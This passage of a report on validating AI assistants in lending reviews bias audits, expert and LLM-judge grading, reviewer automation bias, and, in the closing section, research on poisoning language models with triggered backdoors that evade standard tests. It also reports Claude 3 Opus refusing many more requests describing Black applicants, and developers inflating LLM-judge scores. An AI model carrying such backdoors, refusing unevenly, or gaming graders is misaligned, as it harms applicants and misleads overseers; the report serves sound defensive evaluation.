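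A paired audit needs a different calculation because both groups consist of the same applications. McNemar's test uses only the pairs in which the two versions get different results. If the signal makes no difference, about half of these pairs should favour each version. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-percentage-point gap when 3% of pairs differ, a bank would need about 2,400 pairs. That is few enough to rerun the audit whenever the model or its instructions change.

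The gap alone may not show how many decisions changed. Among 1,000 pairs, a 12-point gap could mean that 120 applicants lost approval because of the signal and none gained it, or that 300 lost it and 180 gained it.

### Race in mortgage decisions

Bowen, Stein and colleagues ran the first paired audit of language models in lending, reported in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024) and more fully in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (2025). They took 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, combining three credit scores with two races. They had GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time, approve or reject each version and pick an interest rate. In further experiments, they replaced the stated race with a typically Black or white name, or with the state's city with the largest or smallest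 share of Black residents. They also tested age and sex.

| Signal changed | Effect on approval rate | Effect on interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Black instead of white, stated | −8.5 points | +0.35 points |
| Typically Black name | −1.3 points | +0.10 points |
| City with most Black residents | no clear difference | +0.06 points |
| Age 70 instead of 30 | −1.6 points | +0.17 points |
| Female instead of male | no clear difference | no clear difference |

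The 8.5-point gap is about as large as the effect of a 120-point drop in credit score. The model would still pass the four-fifths rule. It approved 91% of applications overall, which implies approval rates of about 95% for white applicants and 87% for Black applicants, a ratio of 0.91. But its denial rate was nearly three times as high for Black applicants as for white applicants.

The gaps were larger for people with weaker credit. Bowen and colleagues estimate that a Black applicant with a credit score of 654 and an average loan of $334,000 would pay about $35,700 more in interest over 30 years.

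Seven other models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI received the same applications, and all eight models set higher rates for Black applicants. Claude 3 Opus also answered only 74% of requests that described the applicant as Black, but nearly all of those that described the applicant as white. An audit that discarded refusals would miss this difference.

Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, found racial gaps in several downloadable models from mid-2024. In their simplest test, they gave a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model only an applicant's race and credit score. At low credit scores, it set higher interest rates for Black applicants but was also more confident about approving their loans. An audit of approvals alone would therefore have found the opposite bias from an audit of interest rates.

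A more recent audit found no gap. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Google's Gemma 3 12B 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications that differed only in a typically Black or white name. It approved 27.27% of the white versions and 27.13% of the Black ones. Only 22 pairs had different results, with 12 favouring the white version and 10 the Black version. These counts make a true gap of one percentage point or more unlikely. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B also treated the two sets of names alike. But the researchers, who work at the Bank of England, found racial information inside the models that could change decisions if the instructions were altered or the models were trained further, so a bank can't assume the result will hold after such changes.

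Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, changed the neighbourhood instead of the name and reached a different result. They used 8,373 real applications from five US states, all denied by lenders. Each came from a neighbourhood with a large Black, Hispanic or Asian population. The researchers made a copy of each application, replacing the neighbourhood's details with those of a mostly white neighbourhood with a similar income level in the same metropolitan area. The prompt gave the percentage of minority residents but not the applicant's name or race.

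Llama 3.1 8B denied 54.7% of applications from Hispanic areas in New York, but 34.0% when the same applications came from white areas. Its gap averaged 12.0 points across all states and groups. The average gap was 8.8 points for a version of Llama trained for finance, 4.1 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.6 for Mistral 7B.

Both 2026 audits tested Llama 3.1 8B, so the model alone can't explain why one found a large gap and the other found none. Tripathy and Buckmann included a credit score in their prompts, but Agarwal and colleagues did not, and they acknowledge that the missing information may have led models to rely more on the neighbourhood. Their prompts also stated the percentage of minority residents, a figure that a lender could leave out. The 12-point gap is good evidence that this model will use a racial signal if given one, but it doesn't show how the model would respond to a full credit file.

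The reasons for denial also differed. Mistral denied nearly the same share of both versions, but among the New York applications it denied in both, it gave "Other" as a reason 51.3% of the time when the area was Hispanic and 7.7% when it was white. An applicant denied for "Other" doesn't know what to fix before applying again. Llama 3.1 8B cited inadequate collateral more often for minority areas, although the loan was the same share of the property's value. Either reason could pass a filter that checks one letter at a time.

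These mortgage audits cover models from 2024 or relatively small downloadable ones, so they don't establish how the largest models of late 2026 would decide.

### Complaints and investment advice

Customers also reveal something about themselves by how they write. Priest tested whether this affects models' decisions, using complaints that US customers had sent to the CFPB. Two language models rewrote each complaint in 36 styles meant to suggest different ages, levels of education, social classes and places, with instructions to keep every fact. Three models, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and Jev, then decided whether the company should pay the customer, take some other action or do nothing.

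On 1,000 complaints set aside for the final test, no gap in payment rates between groups exceeded 0.5 percentage points. The largest gap was between college-educated and high-school styles, where GPT-4o-mini's adverse impact ratio was 0.947. Adding or removing facts that mattered to the case had an effect at least 49 times the size of the largest style gap.

GPT-4o-mini made different payment decisions on two versions of the same complaint 3.8% of the time, and GPT-5-mini did so 6.3% of the time. For 22.9% of complaints, GPT-5-mini awarded money for some of the 36 styles and not for others. Most of these differences cancelled out across groups, so they are stronger evidence of arbitrary decisions than of bias against a group.

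Some of the rewrites may have changed the facts. Two other models checked a sample and flagged material changes in 3.3% and 11.7% of them. Decisions still differed almost as often among rewrites that neither model had flagged.

Choukhmane and colleagues asked 1,000 US adults to write their own requests for investment advice to a language model. They randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to the requests that did not reveal the writer's sex. The female label lowered the recommended share in diversified stock funds by 0.54 percentage points. The recommended share was a further 0.96 points lower for requests written by women, whichever label they carried. Race labels had no detectable effect.

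A paired audit would find only the 0.54 points, because it holds the wording of the request constant. The other 0.96 points may not be unfair, since women asked about debt and safe deposits more often, and some of the difference may reflect what they wanted. But in a simulation of people who followed the advice for decades, the small differences added up to about $60,000 less wealth at age 60 with women's original requests than with men's.

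The gender experiment used GPT-5.2, but other models show a similar pattern. Choukhmane and colleagues cite a study by Foltyn and Olsson that found an average gender gap of 1.8 points in recommended stocks across 33 models.

Much larger gaps in another audit are harder to interpret. Mahajan (2026), in *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset*, collected 31,734 answers from GPT-4o for invented Indian customers who differed in sex, caste, education, district and other details. The customers' profiles contained no figures for wealth, income or savings, so the model made up the amounts both before and after the advice. In these figures, men had 60.1% more than comparable women before the advice and 46.8% more after it, so the relative gap shrank. The gaps are evidence of the model's assumptions about men and women. The advice itself is more relevant to a bank, and Mahajan found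 that the model more often steered women towards cautious saving and men towards investing and starting a business.

### Removing names

If a name changes the decision, a bank can delete the name before the model reads the file. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested this on job applications in Japan, and nearly all of the gender effect disappeared. This was inevitable, because the applications were identical without the names. But GPT-4o unexpectedly refused 42% of requests in which a placeholder replaced the name.

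Real files contain many clues to an applicant's background besides the name. *Beyond the Name* reports that models can infer it from details such as the languages the applicant speaks. In the mortgage audits, a city was enough to raise the interest rate slightly, and Agarwal and colleagues found their largest gaps without giving any names. A lender that deletes names therefore still has to test the remaining fields, some of which, such as the property's location, may be needed to value the loan.

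### Telling the model to be fair

Bowen and colleagues added the sentence "You should use no bias in making this decision" to GPT-4 Turbo's instructions. The approval gap disappeared, and the gap in interest rates fell from 0.35 to 0.14 points. An instruction to comply with fair-lending laws removed only about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the gap in rates.

Agarwal and colleagues did not find such a consistent benefit. This table gives the average gap in denial rates, in percentage points, with no fairness instruction and with two of the three they tried:

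| Model | No instruction | "Ignore the neighbourhood" | "You are a fair-lending examiner" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama for finance, 8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |

The third instruction, to make unbiased decisions that comply with the law, increased Qwen's gap to 6.8 points. It also led models to give vaguer reasons. Without an instruction, models gave the reason "Other" significantly more often for minority areas in 20 of 60 combinations of model, state and group. With the instruction, this rose to 35.

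The difference from the 2024 result could come from the smaller models or the less direct racial signal. Agarwal and colleagues also used a single chat format that most of the models had not been trained on, which may have weakened the instructions. A bank can try a fairness instruction at almost no cost, but before relying on it, the bank has to repeat the audit on its own model, including the reasons the model gives.

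Cook and Kazinnik warn that instructions may only mask a bias. They instead calculated a list of numbers that counteracts the racial signal and added it to the model's internal activations as it ran. This reduced the gaps by 33% on average and by up to 70%. Like a probe, this method works only on a model that the bank runs itself.

### Adjusting thresholds

A bank can also change the score an applicant needs. In the earlier example, it could lower the threshold for the group with 600 approvals until it approves 720. Suppose 105 of the additional 120 borrowers repay and 15 default. The bank has corrected 105 mistaken refusals but made 15 bad loans, which also harm the people who took them. If the bank set separate thresholds by race, some applicants would be approved or refused because of their race, which is the unequal treatment that a paired audit looks for and that US fair-lending law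 prohibits.

*The Fair Lending Model* describes an alternative that applies the same rule to everyone. Some participants search for a scoring model with a smaller gap and similar accuracy. The most thorough participants build thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest of those that perform within 1–2% of the best. This may reduce the gap without removing it, and people near the threshold can be approved or rejected depending on which model the bank chooses.

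Sending uncertain cases to a person can also burden some groups more than others. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) argues that past discrimination leaves some groups with thinner credit records and therefore less certain predictions. More of their applications would have to wait for review. Priest found no significant difference between groups when referring the most uncertain 20% of complaints, but notes that the test could have missed one.

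### Letting the model only summarise

In a more cautious design, the language model reads the documents and a separate scoring model makes the decision. This helps because, as Tripathy and Buckmann note, language models usually predict credit risk from tables less well than established scoring models. But they warn that a language model's bias can carry over into the combined system.

*MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that process mortgage applications, gives an example of how this could happen. Researchers asked models which deposits in an applicant's records could be of foreign origin, and changed only the names attached to them. Models flagged deposits with non-English names in 74.0% of cases. If that flag became an input to the score, the scoring model could penalise the applicant without seeing the name. A more structured agent still had an average gap of 33.1 points between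 English and non-English names, down from 58.3.

Free-text summaries may be biased in ways that averages don't reveal. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) studied summaries of job applicants' résumés and found almost no average difference in tone between names, but reported that bias appeared in unusual summaries.

A bank can reduce this risk by having the model copy only specific fields, such as income and existing debts, and having a program check each value against the document. The bank should then change the name or address in the original file and compare the final scores, because testing the scoring model alone would miss bias in the summary. None of the lending audits described here tests such a combined system from file to decision.

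### Invented and real applicants

Paired audits vary only the applicant's group, but real groups of applicants also differ in other ways. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* examines the decisions of US lenders and finds that minority applicants tend to have much lower credit scores and higher leverage (more debt relative to what they own). These and other observable risks explain most of the gap in denials, leaving 1 to 2 percentage points unexplained. A model that passes every paired audit could therefore still deny minority applicants far more often. The bank would need to find out whether the factors it uses predict repayment, which paired audits can't show because invented applicants never repay or default.

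Bowen and colleagues partly addressed this with 1,000 real loans whose later payments they could follow. Black borrowers were no more likely to fall behind than white borrowers. When given their race, GPT-4 Turbo still recommended rates 0.43 points higher for Black borrowers than for white borrowers with similar credit. This is strong evidence that the model was not using race to predict risk accurately, but lenders had approved all of these borrowers, so the comparison doesn't cover people who were turned down.

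Some invented applicants are also unrealistic. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) points out that changing someone's race while keeping the same postcode can produce a combination that rarely exists, because neighbourhoods are segregated. It proposes comparing real people from different groups who have similar finances. This avoids unrealistic combinations, but the people may differ in ways the lender hasn't recorded, so the comparison no longer isolates the effect of race.

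Whether a biased model makes things worse also depends on what it replaces. *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* finds that minority borrowers had less access to loans than otherwise identical white borrowers, even at the same bank with the same loan officer. Older automated underwriting was associated with smaller gaps in access but slightly larger gaps in cost. To learn whether a language model would narrow or widen these gaps, a lender would have to compare the model's decisions with those of its current staff and software on the same applications.

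## Studies of feedback from trainers and financial experts

Filters, detectors and audits all depend on people to judge which answers are good, and people do this in four ways. Trainers compare pairs of answers during the model's training. Finance professionals write rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading an answer. Staff correct drafts while the assistant is in use, and someone with authority approves each new version. A trainer who prefers an answer with a wrong fee can harm more customers than a staff member who misses the fee in one customer's draft, because the trainer's choice teaches the model to write more answers like it.

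### Learning a score from comparisons

Developers turn trainers' choices into scores with a formula that two statisticians, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, published in 1952:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)).

Here P is the chance that a trainer prefers answer A to answer B, r is the score of each answer, and σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x), which turns a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. A difference of 1 gives 1 ÷ (1 + 0.37), or 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Developers train a separate program, called a reward model, to give scores that fit the trainers' choices as closely as possible. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

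The formula does not measure whether an answer is true. Suppose the mortgage customer is in the third year of the loan, when the fee can be at most 1%. Answer A is warm and confident but wrongly gives the fee as 2%. Answer B correctly gives 1% but first asks when the loan began. If 73 of 100 trainers prefer A, the reward model learns to score it one point higher than B.

Adding a few experts may not fix this. Suppose loan officers make a fifth of the comparisons, look up the rule, and choose B 90% of the time. Trainers and officers together would still choose A in 60% of comparisons (0.8 × 73% + 0.2 × 10%), so A's score would stay about 0.4 points higher than B's. The bank should instead let the officers decide which answers are correct and ask other trainers only about tone.

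Customer ratings have the same weakness. For example, a customer may give a thumbs-up to advice to pay off a mortgage early, then be charged a fee for doing so weeks later. A model trained on such ratings could learn to flatter users, and attackers could submit false ratings. None of the finance studies described here measures how much flattery a model learns from its users.

There is some indirect evidence that polished reports can be inaccurate. *ICBCBench* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI research tools on factual questions and on longer reports. An LLM judge graded the reports using rubrics written by experts. Grok-3 DeepSearch answered only 10% of the English questions correctly, but its English reports scored 56 out of 100. OpenAI's o3 deep research had the best English report score, 72, and answered 37.5% of the questions correctly. The paper calls this an "illusion of competence".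 But the questions and the reports were separate tasks, so a low score on the questions doesn't show that the reports contained false facts. Systems that did better on one task also tended to do better on the other.

### Rubrics written by finance professionals

An expert who writes a rubric must say in advance what a good answer contains. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) includes 600 finance tasks with 10,264 criteria. The finance contributors had a master's degree, a professional qualification in investment analysis or at least six years' experience. They wrote questions that they or their clients would ask, with 10 to 30 criteria for each. Each criterion is either true or false of an answer and has a weight from −10 to 10.

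A rubric for the mortgage question might give 10 points for the correct 1% limit, 6 for the amount of $2,000, and 2 for explaining how to request a payoff statement. It might subtract 10 for a fee from the wrong year. An answer that gave the limit and explained how to request the statement but left out the amount would get 12 of 18 points, or 67%. One that explained how to request the statement but gave the wrong year's fee would get −8, or −44%.

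In a weighted total score, good presentation can make up for a serious mistake. *FrontierFinance* deals with this by rejecting fundamentally invalid spreadsheets before grading. A bank could likewise automatically reject any response that promises loan approval.

The best model in PRBench scored 0.51 out of 1 on all the finance tasks in November 2025, and 0.39 on the harder half. The second score is low partly because that half was made up of the tasks on which the tested models did worst. Stronger models have appeared since. The scores for each type of criterion are more useful to a bank, because models were better at following instructions than at showing how they reached a conclusion.

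Expert criteria are expensive but seem worth the money. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric research, cites a finding that LLM judges become about 27% more accurate when they use criteria written by humans rather than by a model. The 38 experts for one professional benchmark in the survey are not allowed to use any language model.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *FinProBench*, tried to make rubrics quicker to build by extracting criteria from 1,723 documents that finance professionals had already written. A language model listed the features of each document, and the system kept those that appeared in at least 60% of the documents for a given job. New tasks for the same job can reuse most of these criteria, which cuts the estimated time to build a rubric from about four hours to 35 minutes. However, the method could reward features that are common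 but not good, such as a disclaimer that readers don't understand, if most reports contained one. The documents also came from public sources, so they are a poor guide to private conversations with borrowers.

*FinAutoRubric* (2026) points out that experts have to update rubrics item by item as dates and figures change, and that the correct standard differs between institutions. If one lender waives its prepayment fee for customers who are moving house and another does not, they can't use the same rubric to grade an answer about that fee.

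### How often experts agree

Even with detailed criteria, experts often disagree about whether an answer meets them. Akyürek and colleagues had two experts grade answers to 101 tasks in finance and law. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.589. Kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If each expert marked 60% of the criteria as met, they would agree by chance 52% of the time, and a kappa of 0.589 would mean that they agreed on about 80% of the criteria. Experts agreed much more on what to look for, accepting 93.9% of the criteria that other experts had written.

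Without specific criteria, experts' ratings can agree little more than they would by chance. In *Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP* (Mohsin, 2025), five expert annotators rated qualities such as clarity, completeness and factual accuracy from 1 to 5 in answers about the annual reports of seven technology companies. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement corrected for chance, ranged from −0.07 to 0.13 and never exceeded 0.10 for factual accuracy.

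The low agreement between annotators doesn't show that experts can't recognise a wrong fee, because most average ratings were close to 4, which left little variation to agree about. Nearly all of each annotator's published averages are also multiples of 1/21, and there were 21 reports. This suggests that the annotators gave a single rating to all ten answers about a report, although the paper describes a separate rating for each answer. It is much harder to agree on one rating for ten answers than on a rating for each.

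Agreement was higher in *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (2025), where three financial professionals checked samples from 21 types of task. Their kappa ranged from 0.64 to 0.84. These figures measure only how well the experts agreed with one another, though the paper presents them as evidence that its LLM judges can replicate expert reviews.

A bank can learn from these disagreements if it doesn't average the labels. If two compliance lawyers disagree about whether "you would probably qualify" is a promise of approval, the policy is probably unclear, and more labelling won't teach a filter which statements count as promises. The bank has to decide, write the decision into the policy, and relabel the affected examples.

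### When a language model does the grading

LLM judges can apply a rubric to far more answers than experts can. In PRBench, two OpenAI judges agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, while Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed somewhat less. Li and colleagues found a similar result when people and LLM judges compared pairs of reports. *Fund2Persona* (2026) compared people's preferences between pieces of personalised financial advice with those of LLM judges, and *Fin-RATE* (2026) compared the scores that people and LLM judges gave to answers about company filings.

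| Study | Measure | Experts with each other | LLM judges with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akyürek and colleagues | Cohen's kappa | 0.589 | 0.535–0.605 |
| Li and colleagues | Same preference between two reports | 71.1% | 72.9% |
| *Fund2Persona* | Same preference between two pieces of advice | – | 78.7% |
| *Fin-RATE* | Agreement score out of 100 | – | 88.8–90.5 |

The higher figures are weaker evidence than they look. *Fin-RATE* combined three judges and chose their weights to maximise agreement with the human ratings, so agreement would probably be lower on new answers. In *Fund2Persona*, only five of the 15 people worked in finance, and guessing would have produced 50% agreement. Li and colleagues excluded samples on which the experts agreed poorly, leaving 36 samples from 15 questions, but a bank can't exclude its difficult cases.

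Li and colleagues also found that different LLM judges' scores for the same report were 5.8 points apart on average, compared with 15.4 points for different experts. They describe this as "super-human scoring stability". But if every judge always overlooked the year of a fee, their scores could be stable and still be wrong. In Yang's tests of filters, LLM judges often missed the same cases, so agreement between them is not strong evidence that they are right.

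*Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues, 2026) lists 19 ways LLM judges can go wrong. A judge may prefer the first answer it reads, the longer answer, or one from its own family of models. It may reward an invented citation for looking authoritative. Developers can also raise a system's scores from the judge without making the system more accurate, which may have happened with FinRAG-12B.

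Some of the remedies are easy to apply. A bank can show the judge each pair of answers in both orders, keep the judge's version and instructions fixed, and use judges from different model families. It should compare their scores with experts' grades, and send disagreements to an expert instead of averaging the scores. Payzun and colleagues, of the Italian firm Prometeia, base their advice on experience with financial institutions and on earlier research. They report no experiment that measures how much each remedy helps.

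They mainly argue that a bank has to validate the whole system, because a good benchmark score is weak evidence of how the system will work with the bank's own documents, software and staff procedures. They want evidence on data, model design, performance, governance and technical implementation. For an assistant that takes actions, this includes a record of each step, since the assistant can reach a correct final answer while using the wrong source or taking an action it had no permission to take. The validators then recommend approval, approval with conditions, or rejection.

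### A release gate for fraud and money-laundering work

Naik, Dintakurthi and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking LLMOps for Fraud and AML*, propose a procedure of this kind for models that help investigate fraud and money laundering. It decides whether a new model, prompt or setting is ready for use. The proposal, from May 2026, has six stages:

1. **Investigator adjudication.** Investigators review sample cases and record the correct labels, the expected output or a rubric score.
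2. **Fixed checks.** A program rejects any output that has the wrong format, lacks a required field or cited evidence, uses an unapproved label, or includes a prohibited field.
3. **Reference scores.** Other programs measure how closely the output matches the reference answer in meaning and wording.
4. **LLM judges.** Several judges grade the output with a rubric written by investigators. Each gives a short reason and a confidence level, or abstains.
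5. **Promotion or rollback.** The bank releases the new version, or keeps or restores the old one.
6. **Shadow or canary monitoring.** In shadow mode, the new version processes live cases but nobody acts on its output. In a canary release, it handles a small share of the work first.

Suppose a customer received $9,500 from each of six people, but the model writes that the customer sent $9,500 to each of them. The output passes the fixed checks because it has every required field, and it gets a high reference score because it uses almost the same words as the reference answer. Only a judge or an investigator who checks the direction of the payments against the evidence would catch the error.

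If the judges disagree or have low confidence, an investigator decides the case and adds it to the reference set. Naik and colleagues would also test the judges by comparing their decisions with those of investigators, swapping the order of answers, hiding which model wrote each one, and including rare offences and badly scanned documents.

Most of the gate remains untested. The experiments mainly measured speed, and better settings raised output from about 630 to 3,600 requests an hour. The benchmark used part of the second stage, because a response counted as successful only if it had the right format and passed some simple checks. The evidence on quality comes from small pilots with artificial data, and in one, Llama 3.1 8B achieved about 85% precision and recall on just four samples. Naik and colleagues report no results for the investigators' reviews, the panel of judges, the release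 decisions or the monitoring after release. They also set no pass marks, so a bank that adopted the gate would have to choose its own and test whether they stop bad versions.

### Reviewers who accept wrong advice

The case for expert review is that some decisions depend on facts or exceptions that the model doesn't have. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, concludes from a case study of lending that human judgement is essential in ambiguous cases. For example, a loan officer may know that an applicant's income fell because of parental leave and is about to recover.

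A drawback of relying on human reviewers is that they may start to approve whatever the machine suggests. This tendency to rely too much on automated advice is called automation bias. *From Text to Trust* (2025) measures overreliance as the share of wrong AI decisions that people accept, and underreliance as the share of right ones they reject.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) tested this with 306 people who each decided ten loan applications. They recorded a decision, saw advice from an AI system that was right 70% of the time, and then decided again. One group saw only the advice. Others could also explore the reasons for it, either on a dashboard or by talking to a chatbot. These are the results for three of the five groups:

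| | Advice only | Dashboard | GPT-4 chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Switched to the right answer when the AI was right | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Final accuracy | 62% | 65% | 63% |
| Average time for the study | 22 min | 34 min | 62 min |

People who had been right almost always gave in when the GPT-4 chatbot gave them wrong advice. Making people commit to a decision first, which banks might try as a safeguard, did not prevent this. People using the chatbot also spent nearly three times as long on the study without becoming clearly more accurate, and every group did worse than the AI system alone.

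The participants were members of the public, not loan officers, and each had few chances to reject bad advice because the AI was wrong on only about three of the ten applications. The researchers added the GPT-4 group after registering their original plan. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a fluent explanation can mislead people than of how often bank staff would follow bad advice.

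An earlier lending experiment, *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), found a smaller effect. Participants, who were not required to have lending experience, followed wrong advice 62.0% of the time without an explanation, 70.9% when the system also showed its predicted outcome, and 62.5% when it showed which features had influenced the advice. *From Text to Trust* found no significant change in accuracy or reliance when people received analysis written by a language model. Explanations don't always make overreliance worse, but none of these experiments shows that they reliably prevent it.

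Workload seems to affect how well people check for mistakes. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI and corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review of research in aviation, medicine and the military, which found that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to attend to. A bank should therefore expect too many approvals if approving a draft takes one click and rejecting it requires a written report.

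Experts may be less prone to automation bias when they do their own work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) identified four studies that found no automation bias, and all four had experts doing tasks that fitted their jobs. Three other studies of experts doing such tasks found only weak evidence of it. Many of the studies with stronger effects used paid online workers who had little reason to check the advice carefully.

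### Reviewers who reject right advice

Bank staff can also make the opposite mistake. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran an experiment for the European Commission with 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, 705 of them in banking (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The bankers chose one person from each of several pairs. The people in the pairs had played a game in which they received a loan and decided how much to repay. Some bankers had no AI advice, some had advice from a system that used sex and nationality, and others had advice from a "fair" system that ignored both.

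Even when the AI strongly favoured one applicant, the professionals chose that person only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair system than the discriminatory one.

The advice still changed whom the professionals favoured. They favoured women when they had no AI, but switched to men when they used the discriminatory system, which preferred men. The fair system removed the gender gap but did not reduce the nationality bias, partly because people overrode it to suit their own preferences. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The result is persuasive because the participants were professionals, but they chose between two strangers in a repayment game, without most of the information a loan officer would normally have.

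In interviews, participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. A lender could provide both by requiring a specific reason for each override and later comparing the overridden cases with repayments, though it could make this comparison only for loans it had made.

### How much people can read

Suppose an assistant gives 100,000 answers a day and experts read a random 1% of them. At two minutes each, those 1,000 answers take about 33 hours a day, more than four people could do in eight hours without a break. Reading every answer would take about 3,300 hours a day. Two minutes may be too little if the reviewer has to find the customer's contract and the correct fee schedule.

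If 1% of a bank's 100,000 daily answers are bad, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about ten of the 1,000 bad answers, and the other 990 will go unread. Random sampling can therefore estimate the error rate, but it doesn't protect individual customers. Finding ten bad answers in the sample would put the true rate between about 0.5% and 1.8%, with 95% confidence. This assumes that reviewers recognise every bad answer. If they notice only six of the ten, the bank will estimate a rate of 0.6%.

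The bank can find more errors for the same effort by using a probe or another detector to choose which answers experts read first. The bank still needs the random sample to estimate the overall error rate.

Rare errors also encourage reviewers to approve answers out of habit, since a reviewer who approved everything without reading it would be right 99% of the time. Neither the 2025 loan experiment nor the Commission's experiment followed people through months of routine work, so they don't show how quickly attention fades. A bank can measure this by secretly adding answers with known errors to the review queue. If it adds 50 a day and reviewers catch 30, they are missing 40% of these errors. The extra reading takes less than two hours a day, and a falling catch rate would be a sign that reviewers need fewer cases, more time or a different task.

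## Poisoning experiments and measurements of drift

Test results describe an assistant as it was on the day of the test. They can go out of date through data poisoning, in which someone plants material that makes the model misbehave, or through drift, in which the questions, the right answers or the model change in the ordinary course of business.

### Who could plant false material

| Where the material goes | Examples | Who could put it there |
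|---|---|---|
| Pre-training text, from which a model first learns language | Public web pages | Anyone who can publish or edit a web page |
| Fine-tuning data, which adapts a finished model to banking | Sample answers, labelled conversations | Bank staff, data contractors, software suppliers |
| Retrieved documents and stored memory | Fee schedules, uploaded files, notes the assistant keeps about a customer | Staff who can edit the document store, customers who upload files, owners of websites the assistant searches |
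| Customer feedback | Ratings, corrections | Any customer, or one person with many accounts |

A bank has the least control over pre-training text because it usually buys or downloads a finished model. It has much more control over its document store, but a false document there can do harm sooner. The assistant can quote the document as soon as the search program finds it, whereas planted training examples and ratings have no effect until someone trains a model on them.

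### How few documents are enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker needs a large amount of text to poison a model trained on an enormous amount. The researchers, most of them from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The model was supposed to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

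The attack worked on every size of model with 250 poisoned documents, and on none with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and only 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The attack's success therefore depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training text.

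The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which is closer to what a bank might do itself. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000, about the size of FinRAG-12B's training set, barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. Without the trigger, the poisoned models still refused harmful requests and scored about as well as unpoisoned ones on standard tests, so a bank's usual tests would have missed the backdoor.

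Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach a model, and a backdoor that makes an assistant pay the wrong person might take more poisoned examples. Developers also train commercial models further after pre-training, and the study did not test whether its backdoors would survive that training. In one experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. The results are a good reason not to judge safety by the percentage of poisoned data, but they don't show that 250 web pages could compromise the model behind a bank's assistant today.

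### When clean data strengthens the poison

In some cases poisoned data works only after someone adds clean data to it. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German. They then had it continue lists of numbers from a user called Michael, so none of the 5,000 resulting examples contained a German word. An ordinary copy of the model trained on these examples never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 similar lists, which the model had written for users with other names or no name, without the German instruction. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. Training for longer on the poisoned examples alone did not have this effect.

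The likely explanation is that the name and the number task always occur together in the poisoned examples. The model links German to the task, which doesn't come up in ordinary conversation. The clean examples show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the only cue. Clarke and colleagues express this in a formula for L, the share of the behaviour that appears when the trigger is present:

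L = 1 ÷ (1 + c/P + c/(a + qN)).

P is the number of poisoned examples and N the number of clean ones. The similarity q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for the same task without the trigger. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. If a = 50 and c = 1,500, then L is 3% with 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 76%, while adding the same amount of unrelated data leaves it at 3%. The 76% is close to the measured 72%, but the researchers chose the constants for illustration, so the match is weak evidence for the formula. They did confirm that unrelated data has no such effect, as the model never answered in German when general instructions replaced the clean number lists.

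The effect was smaller for harmful behaviour. In another experiment, the poisoned examples showed a model cheating on tasks when given an unusual instruction, which served as the trigger. Qwen3-8B trained only on these examples gave misaligned (broadly, harmful) answers 6.7% of the time when the instruction was present. When these examples made up only a fifth of a training set of the same size, the rate was 15.7% with the instruction and 4.5% without it. By contrast, training on risky financial advice made a model misaligned on every prompt. Adding a trigger and general instruction data confined the misalignment to prompts with the trigger, so an ordinary test would not find it.

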